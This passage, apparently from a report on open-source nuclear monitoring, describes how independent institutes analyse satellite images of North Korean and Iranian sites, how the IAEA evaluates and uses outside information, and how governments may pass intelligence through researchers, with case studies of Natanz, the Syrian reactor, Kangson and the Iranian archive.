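Visible activity at a nuclear test site can be hard to explain. In April 2017, 38 North reported signs that North Korea was preparing a test, and upcoming public holidays would have suited one. Town's team knew that North Korea could prepare a test unseen, so they hedged about why this activity was in the open. The images also showed people at the site apparently playing volleyball, and no test took place until September. North Korean diplomats have told Wit that they follow 38 North, and he thinks the government times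 some activity so that satellites will see it, either to send signals or to confuse people.

The November report is less careful in expressing confidence than in its measurements. It calls the new plant "possible", "suspected" and "probable" in different places. American intelligence agencies assign numbers to some of these terms, with "probable" meaning 55 to 80 percent, but a reader of 38 North cannot tell whether the three words express one level of confidence or three.

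At least two or three analysts look at each image before the article goes to the editors. Town gave The World the example of a shape at a launch site that could have been a missile launcher or "four trucks really close together". She said the analysts could not be certain because each pixel covered an area about 18 inches (46 centimetres) wide.

Newspapers covered the Yongbyon report within two days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Pyongyang appears to be modernizing its Yongbyon nuclear complex* (2025) kept most of the report's qualifications but put the heat exchangers on the roof, whereas 38 North had placed them beside the building. Other specialists checked the report more closely. 38 North had seen no sign of activity at the building that receives used reactor fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) cited the 38 North report but described continuing activity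 there in late November. The difference could be due to images taken on different days, since vehicles come and go.

The main inference held up. Kim Jong Un inspected a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon in June 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's Yongbyon expansion raises uranium output concerns*.

### How each design affects what people study

A graduate school gives CNS capable, inexpensive researchers, many of whom read Russian, Chinese or Korean. It also gives the centre a reason to cover many countries and kinds of weapon, since students need a broad education. But most assistants leave after a year or two, so a few permanent staff have to maintain knowledge of particular sites.

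The Institute can answer a technical question within days, often with a number, which suits reporters and congressional staff. As a result, it probably focuses more on countries already in the news, above all Iran and North Korea. Because it is small, it also relies heavily on one person's judgement.

Because 38 North's analysts focus on North Korea, they have years of pictures of the same sites and know what is normal there. This helps them interpret details such as smoke from one chimney or water from one outlet. In the same November report, they noted that cooling water from Yongbyon's newer reactor had repeatedly stopped and started since 2024, and took this as a sign that the reactor was still in testing. A single image would have shown only whether it was on or off. Their knowledge of North Korean sites does not transfer to Iran, which 38 North has no reason to monitor.

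The centres also publish and correct one another's work. Hanham and her CNS colleagues published *That Ain't My Truck* (2014) on 38 North, after working out the shape of two North Korean assembly buildings from photographs and then searching for them on Google Earth. A mistake about Yongbyon has a good chance of being caught because several groups watch the site, but one about a country that only one group follows could go uncorrected for years.

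### The centres in 2026

CNS opened an office in Vermont, on the campus of its parent institution, Middlebury College. *Message to the Middlebury Community from CNS Director Dr. William C. Potter* (Potter, 2026) lists its other offices as Monterey, Washington and Vienna. CNS will stay in Monterey after Middlebury ends its degree programs there in 2027.

Town has directed 38 North since March 2021, and Wit became a distinguished fellow at Stimson. The site still takes outside submissions, but its editors now require authors to declare any use of AI in a draft. It also runs a fellowship for younger scholars.

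Albright still leads the Institute, which spent much of 2026 on the war in Iran. In early March, Rafael Grossi of the IAEA said there was no indication that the new strikes had hit a nuclear site, but Iran's envoy contradicted him. The Greek news site Dnews (2026) reported that the Institute then published images showing damage to the entrances of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz. Albright thought Grossi had probably relied on earlier pictures.

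That November, analysts returned to Yongbyon, where North Korea had added a hall to its older enrichment plant in a few weeks. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute spotted it first and published a joint analysis on the blog Arms Control Wonk. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex expansion may boost weapons-grade uranium production* (2026), the Institute thought the hall might be for making weapons-grade uranium but also listed reactor fuel, support for the existing plant, and research as possible uses.

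## How the IAEA and governments use outside findings, since 1991

The IAEA was an early subscriber to William Potter's trade database in Monterey. It learned in Iraq how much its inspectors could miss. They regularly counted reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on secret enrichment methods in other buildings on the site.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq, and American intelligence helped them decide where to look. That June, Iraqi guards near Fallujah fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away calutrons, machines that use magnetic fields to separate uranium isotopes.

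### What the Board changed

In February 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections at places a state had not declared, and could ask the state for more information. Safeguards agreements already provided for special inspections, but the agency had never used one to look for a hidden plant.

The Board also changed when a state must describe a new plant. The old rule, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes in a footnote, required design information "normally not later than 180 days before" the first nuclear material arrived. A state could therefore build most of a plant before reporting it. Under the new rule, modified Code 3.1, a state must report the plant as soon as it decides to build it. This made outside images more useful, because an undeclared, half-built reactor, which had often been legal, could now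 be evidence of a breach.

The IAEA soon applied the new approach to North Korea, which said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. One plutonium isotope decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. The agency's samples pointed to several separations in different years. In February 1993 its staff showed the Board American satellite images of two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to hold undeclared waste, one of them in a building whose lower floor had been covered with earth. The Board called for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board referred the case to the Security Council.

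The images had come from a government with an obvious interest in the case, but the samples gave the IAEA evidence of its own. The agency still treats information from outsiders in roughly this way. Its legal basis for using such information is the basic safeguards agreement, which requires the agency to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use, including material the state has not declared. The agency can hardly do that using only what the state tells it. In November 2024, the Board asked for a new assessment of Iran "based on all information available", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

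### From a tip to the Security Council

For each state, a group of IAEA staff with different skills collects and evaluates the evidence. Software gathers open-source items automatically, then an analyst checks them and decides whether they matter for safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The group also uses trade data, environmental samples, inspection results and satellite images. Staff can pick the images directly from a supplier's online catalogue.

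The IAEA acquired about 2,800 commercial images in 2025, or about eight a day. Split evenly among the roughly 190 states with safeguards agreements, they would come to about 15 per state for the year. The agency certainly doesn't split them evenly, but with so few images, its analysts also have to choose where to look.

The group chooses partly by working out the routes by which a state could obtain material for one bomb. It sorts these routes by how long they would take: up to two years, two to five years, or longer. It gives more attention to faster routes and to those using more sensitive material. Timing a route through a secret plant requires assumptions about the plant, so experts from member states helped the agency define a model plant with standard processing times. Under this method, a report of suspicious vacuum pumps should matter more in a country that already knows how to build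 centrifuges.

The next step is to judge whether the information is credible, even when it comes from a powerful government. In March 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. His staff had compared the letters with genuine ones and with public facts about the officials who had supposedly signed them. The American government had given the agency the documents.

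If an item passes these checks, the staff compare it with the state's declarations, earlier inspection records and their own images. This resolves many questions, because the state has already declared the new building or an inspector has been inside it. If a question remains, the agency asks the state to explain. Under the Additional Protocol, it must do this before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Inspectors may then visit the place and take samples. If the answers are still inadequate, the Director General reports to the Board, which votes on whether the state has broken its agreement and whether to tell the Security Council.

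A warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, shows how long this can take. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran in September 2018 of storing nuclear material there. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. Iran's explanations did not satisfy them. The Board found Iran in non-compliance over this and other undeclared sites in June 2025, but did not report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost eight years after Netanyahu's accusation. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 23 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Russia and China can also veto any action by the Security Council.

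### Where an outside report enters

An independent analyst's report usually enters the IAEA's review at the start, as part of the information the agency collects. It may lead staff to buy a satellite image or re-examine an old one. Diplomats may also read about the report in the news and later ask about it at a Board meeting.

The IAEA seldom names the outside analysts whose findings it uses. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that it was following Iran's nuclear sites through "commercially available satellite imagery and open sources", and it is usually no more specific than that. It has good reason not to be, because much of what it knows about a state is confidential and it has to defend its conclusions to governments that may distrust an institute in Washington. If it named the institute, the accused state could attack the institute instead of addressing the evidence. *Societal Verification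 of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* records such doubts about the neutrality of sources, as well as pushback from the IAEA against outside analysts. The agency's staff also don't need to cite someone else's reading of an image once they have analysed it themselves.

Outsiders can rarely prove that they influenced an inspection. In March 2026, for example, the Institute's images of damage at Natanz contradicted Rafael Grossi. In its June report, the IAEA stated that it had observed the damaged entrance buildings in commercial images on 3 March. The Institute may have prompted the IAEA to look again, or the IAEA may have received a newer image.

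Information also passes from the IAEA to outside groups. In its *Communication dated 5 March 2014* (2014), the Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA complained that NGOs and news agencies were circulating information attributed to officials close to the agency. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) was analysing the IAEA's own June report on Iran, so its main findings were the agency's. This creates a risk of circular evidence. If an institute repeats something it learned from the IAEA and the IAEA then collects the article, the article may look independent but adds no confirmation.

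The IAEA cooperates with outsiders more openly on methods than on findings. Gastelum and Feldman, in *The International Safeguards Working Group on Open Source and Geospatial Information*, describe a professional group founded in 2012 where specialists share ways of analysing text, images and trade data for safeguards. An IAEA official wrote the introduction to the group's special journal issue, and agency staff were among the contributors. Most other contributors came from government laboratories and research centres, with a few from universities such as King's College London.

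### The dispute over third-party information, 2012 to 2014

For decades the IAEA decided how often to inspect mainly by the type of facility, so similar plants in two countries with the same kind of agreement got similar inspections. In 2002 it began tailoring inspections to the state as a whole, at first only in states where it had already concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the inspection plans took account of each state's characteristics and all other relevant information about it. The agency later wanted to extend this "state-level concept" to every state with a safeguards agreement.

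Russia objected most strongly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), it asked whether using third-party information would make safeguards biased and subjective. Other governments asked whether the IAEA could manage and check so much data, and whether its deep investigation of Iran was a trial run for what it planned to do routinely elsewhere.

Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, said that the old system of checks treated states with the same legal obligations alike, whatever their alliances or political system. Under the new system, he said, the Secretariat, the IAEA's professional staff, would decide how often and how intensively to check each state, using third-party information and "State-specific factors". Russia feared that these would allow politics to influence the checks.

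At the General Conference's request, the Director General explained the plan in August 2013 in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Member states were not satisfied, and after a year of consultations he submitted a much longer answer, the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014). It placed the concept within the existing legal framework and limited the state-specific factors to six:

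- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn for the state
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its own accounting system
- the agency's ability to carry out particular measures there
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation
- the agency's experience of safeguards in the state

The Secretariat also gave assurances that the concept created no new rights or obligations, and that it was not a way to get Additional Protocol access from a state without a Protocol. Iran had made a similar point that March, arguing that possessing open-source information did not entitle the agency to demand more access than the safeguards agreement allowed. That is correct, but the agreement already allows the agency to ask for explanations and, in some circumstances, a special inspection, and a newspaper article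 can be the reason for using these powers.

Russia's concern about bias was reasonable. The United States and its allies have the best satellites, and most of the well-known independent institutes are in those countries. Of the six factors, cooperation is also the hardest to assess by a fixed rule. But excluding third-party information would have left the agency as poorly informed as it was in 1991 and mostly helped states with something to hide. The agency guards against bias by checking information before acting on it, and its rejection of the Niger documents is evidence that it will reject American material.

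In practice the change has been modest. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used its latest method to prepare or update plans for 45 states, all with an Additional Protocol and the fuller conclusion. It expected the average number of visits to stay the same or fall in almost all of these states. Experts from Russia and other countries helped develop the method.

### A new reactor at Yongbyon

North Korea expelled the last IAEA inspectors in April 2009, and the agency has since monitored Yongbyon by satellite, as independent analysts do. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that the agency was ready to verify the country's program if given the chance (UN News, 2025). The agency's monitoring can be compared fairly directly with that of independent analysts in the case of Yongbyon's experimental light-water reactor, which started up in late 2023.

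North Korea began building the reactor in 2010 and told Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American scientist, that it would produce about 100 megawatts of heat. The reactor draws cooling water from a river and returns it through an outfall that satellites can photograph.

| Date | Observer | Indicator | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 38 North | Water flowing from the reactor's cooling system, and construction nearby | The reactor was nearing completion and operation |
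| From mid-October 2023 | IAEA | A strong outflow of cooling water and more activity around the reactor | Consistent with commissioning, the tests and gradual start-up of a new reactor |
| By 21 December 2023 | IAEA | The outflow was warm | The reactor had probably begun a self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 2024 to November 2025 | 38 North | The outflow repeatedly stopped and started | The reactor was still in testing |

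Flowing water alone shows only that the pumps are running, and engineers test pumps long before they load any fuel. Warm water is much better evidence that a reactor is operating. A reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat might turn 25 of them into electricity and send the other 75 into the river. Assuming its pumps moved two cubic metres of water a second, the water would come out about 9 degrees Celsius warmer than it went in. At 5 percent power, with no electricity generated, the difference would be only about 0.6 degrees. A thermal satellite image with pixels far wider than the outfall could easily fail to show that. Operators start a new reactor at very low power, so the first chain reaction may have happened some time before anyone saw warm water.

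38 North reported publicly in April 2023 that the reactor was close to operating, several months before the IAEA observed stronger signs in the autumn that it had started. Grossi told the Board about the strong outflow in November and announced the warm water publicly on 21 December, adding that the agency could not confirm the reactor's status without access. A week later, South Korea's defence minister said he expected normal operation around the following summer, which was too early if 38 North's later interpretation is right.

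The IAEA and outside analysts relied largely on observations of the same discharged water, so their agreement is stronger evidence about what came out of the pipe than about what was happening inside the reactor. The IAEA's announcement mattered more to governments because the agency is responsible for safeguards, although its inspectors had been no closer to the building than 38 North's analysts.

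### Governments, legislatures and the UN panel

Governments use outside work partly because they can share it. Ulrich and colleagues describe a partnership that began in 2018 between CSIS and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government. Analysis that uses no classified data can go to allies and even adversaries without revealing what American spy satellites can do. The NGA also runs Tearline, a public website where universities and think tanks publish reports based on commercial images.

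Outside experts also testify to legislatures. In January 2004 Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the US Senate's foreign relations committee what he had seen at Yongbyon with an unofficial delegation. He could confirm that the pool that had held about 8,000 used fuel rods was empty. His hosts had also shown him a jar of what they said was plutonium metal, but he had no instruments to prove what was in it. Most witnesses have no first-hand evidence of this kind and rely on images and documents, which committee members can compare with what intelligence officials tell them in private.

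The Panel of Experts on North Korea, which the Security Council created in 2009 to investigate breaches of sanctions, used outside research more openly than any other UN body. Its eight members gathered information from governments, companies, ship-tracking data and published research. Their reports included satellite images and named many of their sources, so readers could check the reasoning, which they can't do with the IAEA's confidential evaluations. The panel could publish this much partly because it had no inspectors in the country and no inspection agreement to protect.

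In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel closed at the end of April. That October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement outside the UN. It can publish the same kind of evidence, but North Korea's defenders find that evidence easier to dismiss because the members are the United States and its allies or close partners.

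### Iran without inspectors

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian nuclear plants almost every day. Israel attacked on 13 June, the United States joined on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. It returned to the Bushehr power plant at the end of August, according to the IAEA (2026), but Iran kept it out of the bombed sites. New attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped verification again until the IAEA inspected Bushehr that June.

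The IAEA used commercial satellite images to monitor damage above ground. Besides the damage to the entrances at Natanz, it identified a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor and severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab. Iran had reported attacks on both sites but was telling the agency little else, and the agency could use the images to check those reports independently.

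The images also gave the IAEA grounds to request access. On 6 February 2026 it cited the vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels and asked to verify the enriched uranium stored there. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and did not grant access. The lorries could have been carrying the uranium out, bringing in earth to seal the entrance, or doing something else.

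| What the IAEA needed to know | What images could show | What still required access or information from Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the bombed plants | Damaged buildings, blocked entrances and repairs | Whether centrifuges underground still worked |
| Location of the enriched uranium | Vehicles at a known store | Whether the uranium was still there, and how much |
| Whether Iran was still enriching | Activity at known sites | What the activity was, and whether it was happening elsewhere |
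| Number of centrifuges | Changes to known workshops | How many machines Iran had made since the IAEA lost access to the workshops in February 2021 |

Iran's enriched uranium is the hardest item to track by satellite because there is so little of it. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, in the form of uranium hexafluoride. Including the fluorine, the material weighs about 650 kilograms and takes up roughly 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds. Operators keep it in many small cylinders to prevent an accidental chain reaction, but a few lorries could still move all of it between two satellite passes. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

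PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the agency's guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month. Monthly checks maintain an unbroken series of measurements and seals, which lets inspectors account for every cylinder. Once the series breaks, a later picture cannot restore it. Inspectors would have to find the material, measure it again and work out whether any was missing, using records that Iran could have altered in the meantime.

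Iran also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Diplomats believe that the plant is in the same tunnel complex, but in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February 2021, Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the rule that the Board adopted after Iraq. If it had followed the rule, inspectors would probably have had the plant's design and known its location before the bombing.

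## Research institutes as outlets for government intelligence, since 2002

Governments usually give intelligence to the IAEA in confidence. When a government also wants the public to know something, it can tell an outsider where to look and let the outsider publish the evidence. Several of the best-known findings about secret nuclear sites may have started this way, though this is much better documented for some than for others.

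### How a secret becomes a public finding

Suppose an agent inside a smuggling network tells an intelligence service that a country is building a centrifuge plant. Publishing the agent's report could get him killed, and officials are reluctant to release spy satellite pictures. So an official gives a researcher the name of a nearby town and perhaps a hint about the plant's purpose. The researcher searches commercial images, finds a large building that fits, and publishes an annotated picture. Officials can then discuss that picture at a press conference without mentioning the agent. They can also send it to other governments. Vantor (2026), which sells satellite images, promotes this ability to share them as an advantage to its customers.

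Even a vague tip greatly reduces the area a researcher has to search in satellite images. In 2002 the sharpest commercial satellite, QuickBird, covered about 270 square kilometres in one image, so covering Iran would have taken about 6,000 images. If a tip places a building within 10 kilometres of a known point, the search area is only 314 square kilometres, which a handful of images would cover.

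However, the image confirms only that the building exists. The idea of what happens inside may have come from the tip. If the official was wrong, the researcher may still find an unrelated building of about the right size and publish its photograph as evidence for the mistaken claim.

Al-Sayed (2024), in *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order*, argues that by serving as outlets for government intelligence, outside analysts can become part of a state's system of nuclear secrecy, knowingly or not. The government still takes some risk when it shares intelligence with them. The accused country may suspect an informant and start looking for them, or it may empty the site before inspectors arrive. Officials also cannot control what the analysts conclude.

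The researcher gets a discovery that few competitors could have made, and probably more calls from officials and reporters, but depends on sources who choose what to share. If the researcher has promised to keep the tip secret, readers can't take it into account.

### Natanz and Arak, 2002

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012) reports that the group's spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, described two "top secret" nuclear facilities under construction at Natanz and Arak. He said front companies were buying the equipment. The group thought Natanz was a plant for making nuclear fuel.

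The Institute for Science and International Security used the group's rough directions to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, the company that owned QuickBird. It found an image of Natanz from 16 September, according to Iran Watch, a website about Iran's weapons programs. Albright and Hinderstein published their findings in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2002) on 12 December, the day CNN broadcast the story. They concluded that Arak was a heavy water plant. They disagreed with the exiles about Natanz, judging that it was unlikely to be a fuel plant and was most likely a centrifuge plant. In February 2003, after Iran had postponed the visit more than once, Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA went to Natanz and saw centrifuges in a pilot plant, next to halls meant for more than 50,000 of them.

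The American government had known about both sites for some time. Jeffrey Lewis, a researcher now at CNS, described the sequence of events in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He relied mainly on Mark Hibbs, a journalist at the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel*, who had reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected the two sites for about a year, based on spy satellite images and purchasing records. In about June 2002, Washington gave the IAEA the exact coordinates. A few people at the agency then studied the sites in commercial images, two months before the exiles' press conference.

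These accounts fit the credit outsiders usually receive. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (2019) lists Natanz among the breakthroughs of independent experts, but credits them with working out the plant's function, size and capacity rather than finding it.

Nobody has established who told the exiles. Lewis thinks someone leaked the American information to them and they got the details wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied the information. The group also claimed to have its own informants in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security acknowledged that its assessment drew on "confidential sources" as well as the images, but did not say whether they were American officials, diplomats in Vienna or someone else.

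The timing is not clear evidence that Washington was the source either. In late 2002 the Bush administration was preparing for war with Iraq and may not have wanted a second nuclear crisis. *A fragile transparency* (Witjes and Olbrich, 2017) cites a study in which Sean Aday and Steven Livingston argue that the images were used to press the administration to admit what it knew about Iran. But once the images were public, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher presented them on 13 December as evidence of a secret weapons program, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003). The IAEA also had something to gain, because it was still trying to get into the sites.

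### The Syrian reactor, 2007 to 2008

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria. Israel refused to discuss the raid, and Syria's president said the target had been an unused military building. Over the next few weeks, anonymous officials gave reporters more details. On 14 October the *New York Times* reported that Israel had bombed a partly built reactor, apparently modelled on one in North Korea.

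Ten days later the Institute published a commercial satellite image of a site by the Euphrates, taken in August, before the raid. It showed a tall, square building with roughly the same footprint as the reactor building at Yongbyon, and a pumping station on the river. The Institute said this was probably the target. Images taken after the raid showed that Syria had cleared the ground.

Newspapers had already reported leaks naming the Deir ez-Zor region, and analysts could narrow the search to land near a river because a reactor in the desert would need water. Nobody has publicly established whether an official also directed the Institute to the building. The exterior alone was weak evidence, since the site had no cooling tower or other obvious sign of a reactor.

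Stronger evidence came on 24 April 2008, when US intelligence officials showed Congress and reporters photographs from inside the building, including the top of a reactor much like Yongbyon's. The officials were confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, partly because they had not found a plant for separating the plutonium. They said they had kept quiet for seven months for fear of provoking Syria into retaliating.

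ElBaradei criticised Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could see it, and the United States for withholding what it knew. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. The Institute had correctly identified the site six months before the American briefing, but the proof that it was a reactor came from intelligence agencies and inspectors.

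The leaks did not necessarily represent government policy. In 2007 the Bush administration was negotiating with North Korea over Yongbyon, and some officials opposed the talks. Those officials had an obvious reason to want the public to hear that North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor, but nobody has shown that they were the reporters' sources.

### Kangson, 2018

Officials' involvement is easier to establish in the case of Kangson, near Pyongyang. On 30 June 2018 the *Washington Post*, citing American officials, reported that North Korea had a secret enrichment plant called Kangson. Two weeks later the journalist Ankit Panda published its location in *The Diplomat*. He had sources in the US government, and Lewis's team at CNS had studied the site in satellite images. The Institute had written in May about a suspected plant with nearly the same name.

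This happened within weeks of Donald Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong Un, on 12 June. Trump had told Americans that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. The disclosure helped officials who thought he was too trusting, but that does not prove what motivated the sources.

An outsider would have had little reason to pick out the building without help, since it was one of many large halls in North Korea's industrial districts. Its appearance also didn't settle its purpose. In December 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued on 38 North that the site lacked equipment he would expect at an enrichment plant. He thought it might make centrifuge parts instead. Other analysts who studied much the same images still believed that it enriched uranium.

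In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim walking between rows of centrifuges, without saying where they were taken. Analysts compared the hall's columns and proportions with satellite images, and several concluded that the hall was at Kangson. By 2025 Rafael Grossi was describing Kangson to the IAEA's Board as an undeclared enrichment plant. This makes the original claim considerably more likely, but no inspector has been inside.

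### The Iranian archive, 2018

Israel made its best-known disclosure directly to the public, then relied on outsiders to interpret it. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of Iran's records of its past work on nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Netanyahu announced the theft on 30 April and said the agents had taken 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on compact discs. Iran called the documents fakes. On 8 May Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, as Netanyahu had urged.

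Israel gave material to the IAEA and to allied governments. It also let some journalists and a group from Harvard read documents that Israeli officials had selected. The Institute obtained many documents over the next few years and published a long series of reports on them. In 2021 it also published a book by Albright and his colleague Sarah Burkhard.

A sceptic could buy the same image of Natanz and interpret it differently, but most people could not check the archive this way because Israel decided who saw which pages. Even if every document is genuine, a selection can mislead by leaving out a cancelled order or a report of failure. The experts who saw the papers generally thought them authentic, and the papers matched much of what the IAEA already knew about Iran's work before 2003.

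Outsiders could test some of the contents. The Institute compared the archive's photographs of buildings with old satellite images to work out where the buildings had stood. The strongest check came from inspectors, who found particles of processed uranium when they took samples at Varamin in 2020. Outside experts have linked the archive to the IAEA's questions about Varamin, one of the three sites for which Iran never gave a credible explanation. The finding is good evidence that the archive led to real sites, but it does not confirm everything people have inferred from the documents. The records also cover work that mostly ended in 2003, so they do not show what Iran intended in 2018, when Netanyahu used them to argue against the agreement.

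### The selective gaze

All four cases concern countries that the United States or Israel regarded as enemies. Israel, which took the archive and may have told the exiles about Natanz, has nuclear weapons that it does not acknowledge.

Critics think this pattern is no coincidence. In *Sensing the ground*, Rothe and Shim (2018) studied campaigners who use satellite images to expose human rights abuses and environmental damage. They collected reports on the projects of Amnesty International and the American Association for the Advancement of Science and sorted them by subject, region and source of images. Rothe and Shim argue that such campaigns reinforce how states see the world, although people often expect them to challenge it. In their examples, powerful organisations in rich countries watch poorer countries. They mention exceptions, such as a researcher who used Google Earth to study the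 American prison camp at Guantánamo Bay.

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, the Princeton workshop report, applies Rothe and Shim's idea of a "selective gaze" to nuclear analysts, whom Rothe and Shim did not study. Witjes and Olbrich give a reason the idea might fit. They describe close ties between the US government, the companies that sell images and the institutes that analyse them, and argue that government and independent work are less separate than they look. Funders, readers and the available images can together lead an institute to study Iran without a tip from an official.

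Christopher Lawrence, a scholar at Georgetown University, makes a related criticism about secrecy. From 2018 to 2020, he observed Western experts as they studied images of Iran and North Korea. His *Woodshedding an Idea* describes how the experts combined satellite data with popular "orientalist" themes, meaning stereotypes of the East as devious and threatening. The Princeton report draws on his work in its own warning against treating secrecy as proof of guilt.

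Boucher said that Iran "clearly intended to harden and bury" the facility at Natanz, and he treated this as evidence of a weapons program. But Iran had reason to protect even a civilian plant, because Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The Institute's own report also noted that Iran had not accepted the stricter reporting rule of the 1990s, so Iran was not yet required to tell the IAEA about the plant.

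Concealment is still relevant evidence when a state has promised to report its nuclear plants. Hiding one that is already working breaks that promise, whatever the plant is for. Lawrence's observations help explain why analysts may infer guilt from secrecy, but they don't show how often the analysts were wrong. In three of the four cases, inspectors later found centrifuges or uranium at the sites the outsiders had identified.

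Selective attention to certain countries mainly distorts the overall picture. Even if every published finding about Iran is correct, a reader could still have a poor idea of which countries have nuclear weapons. Al-Sayed notes a related complaint by the scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka that well-funded institutes have put stopping new nuclear states ahead of disarming existing ones. One exception is the "Nuclear Notebook", a column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that has published estimates of nuclear arsenals since 1987, including those of the United States and its allies.

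### When outsiders contradict officials

Analysts reply that anyone can check a published image, and that their own conclusions do not always support what officials say. The first reply is sound for satellite images if readers can afford the image and have enough training to interpret it, but it does not apply to documents that one government controls.

A report that embarrasses a government may also come from a leak. In September 2002, the Bush administration was saying that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security published a report questioning this claim, three months before the Institute published images of Natanz. He relied partly on information from inside the government, and wrote that some government experts disagreed with the claim and were under pressure to stay silent. After the invasion, American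 investigators concluded that the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets.

Outsiders corrected another mistake, about a factory in Syria. In 2011 news agencies reported that UN investigators suspected the factory, at Hasakah, because its layout resembled plans for a centrifuge plant. Lewis recounts in *Commercial Satellite Imagery* how independent analysts showed that it was a textile factory, contradicting an IAEA official. Frank Pabian's 2015 report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, discusses this false alarm and others, including a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the start of a reactor but was for a hotel.

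### Four questions for readers

A reader can better judge a new disclosure by asking whether there was a tip, who gained from the timing, whether the analysts could have found the site without help, and whether a rival group has reproduced the finding.

Readers have reason to suspect a tip when a report mentions "confidential sources", as the Institute's did in 2002, or gives a location without explaining how the analysts found it. A finding based on a tip can still be true, but someone other than the analysts chose what the public would learn.

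Timing is weaker evidence that a government supplied a discovery, because almost any discovery helps somebody. In 2021 independent analysts found fields of Chinese missile silos in commercial images. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* emphasises that the images did not come from government agencies. The US military command in charge of nuclear weapons still welcomed the news as support for its warnings about China. Analysts could have found the silos without help, since there were more than a hundred of them in open desert, but finding the Kangson site without help would have been much harder.

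| Case | Was there a tip? | Who gained from the timing? | Findable without help? | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Yes, from the exiles and unnamed sources | Iran's opponents, and an IAEA seeking access | Unlikely in 2002 | Inspectors saw centrifuges in 2003 |
| Syrian reactor | Leaks to newspapers, with no proof of a private tip | Possibly officials opposed to talks with North Korea | Unlikely without the leaks | Photographs from inside, then IAEA samples |
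| Kangson | Yes, from American officials | Critics of Trump's talks with Kim | Very unlikely | Disputed in 2020, accepted by the IAEA by 2025, never inspected |
| Iranian archive | Israel supplied the documents | Israel, days before Trump's decision | No | IAEA samples support part of it |

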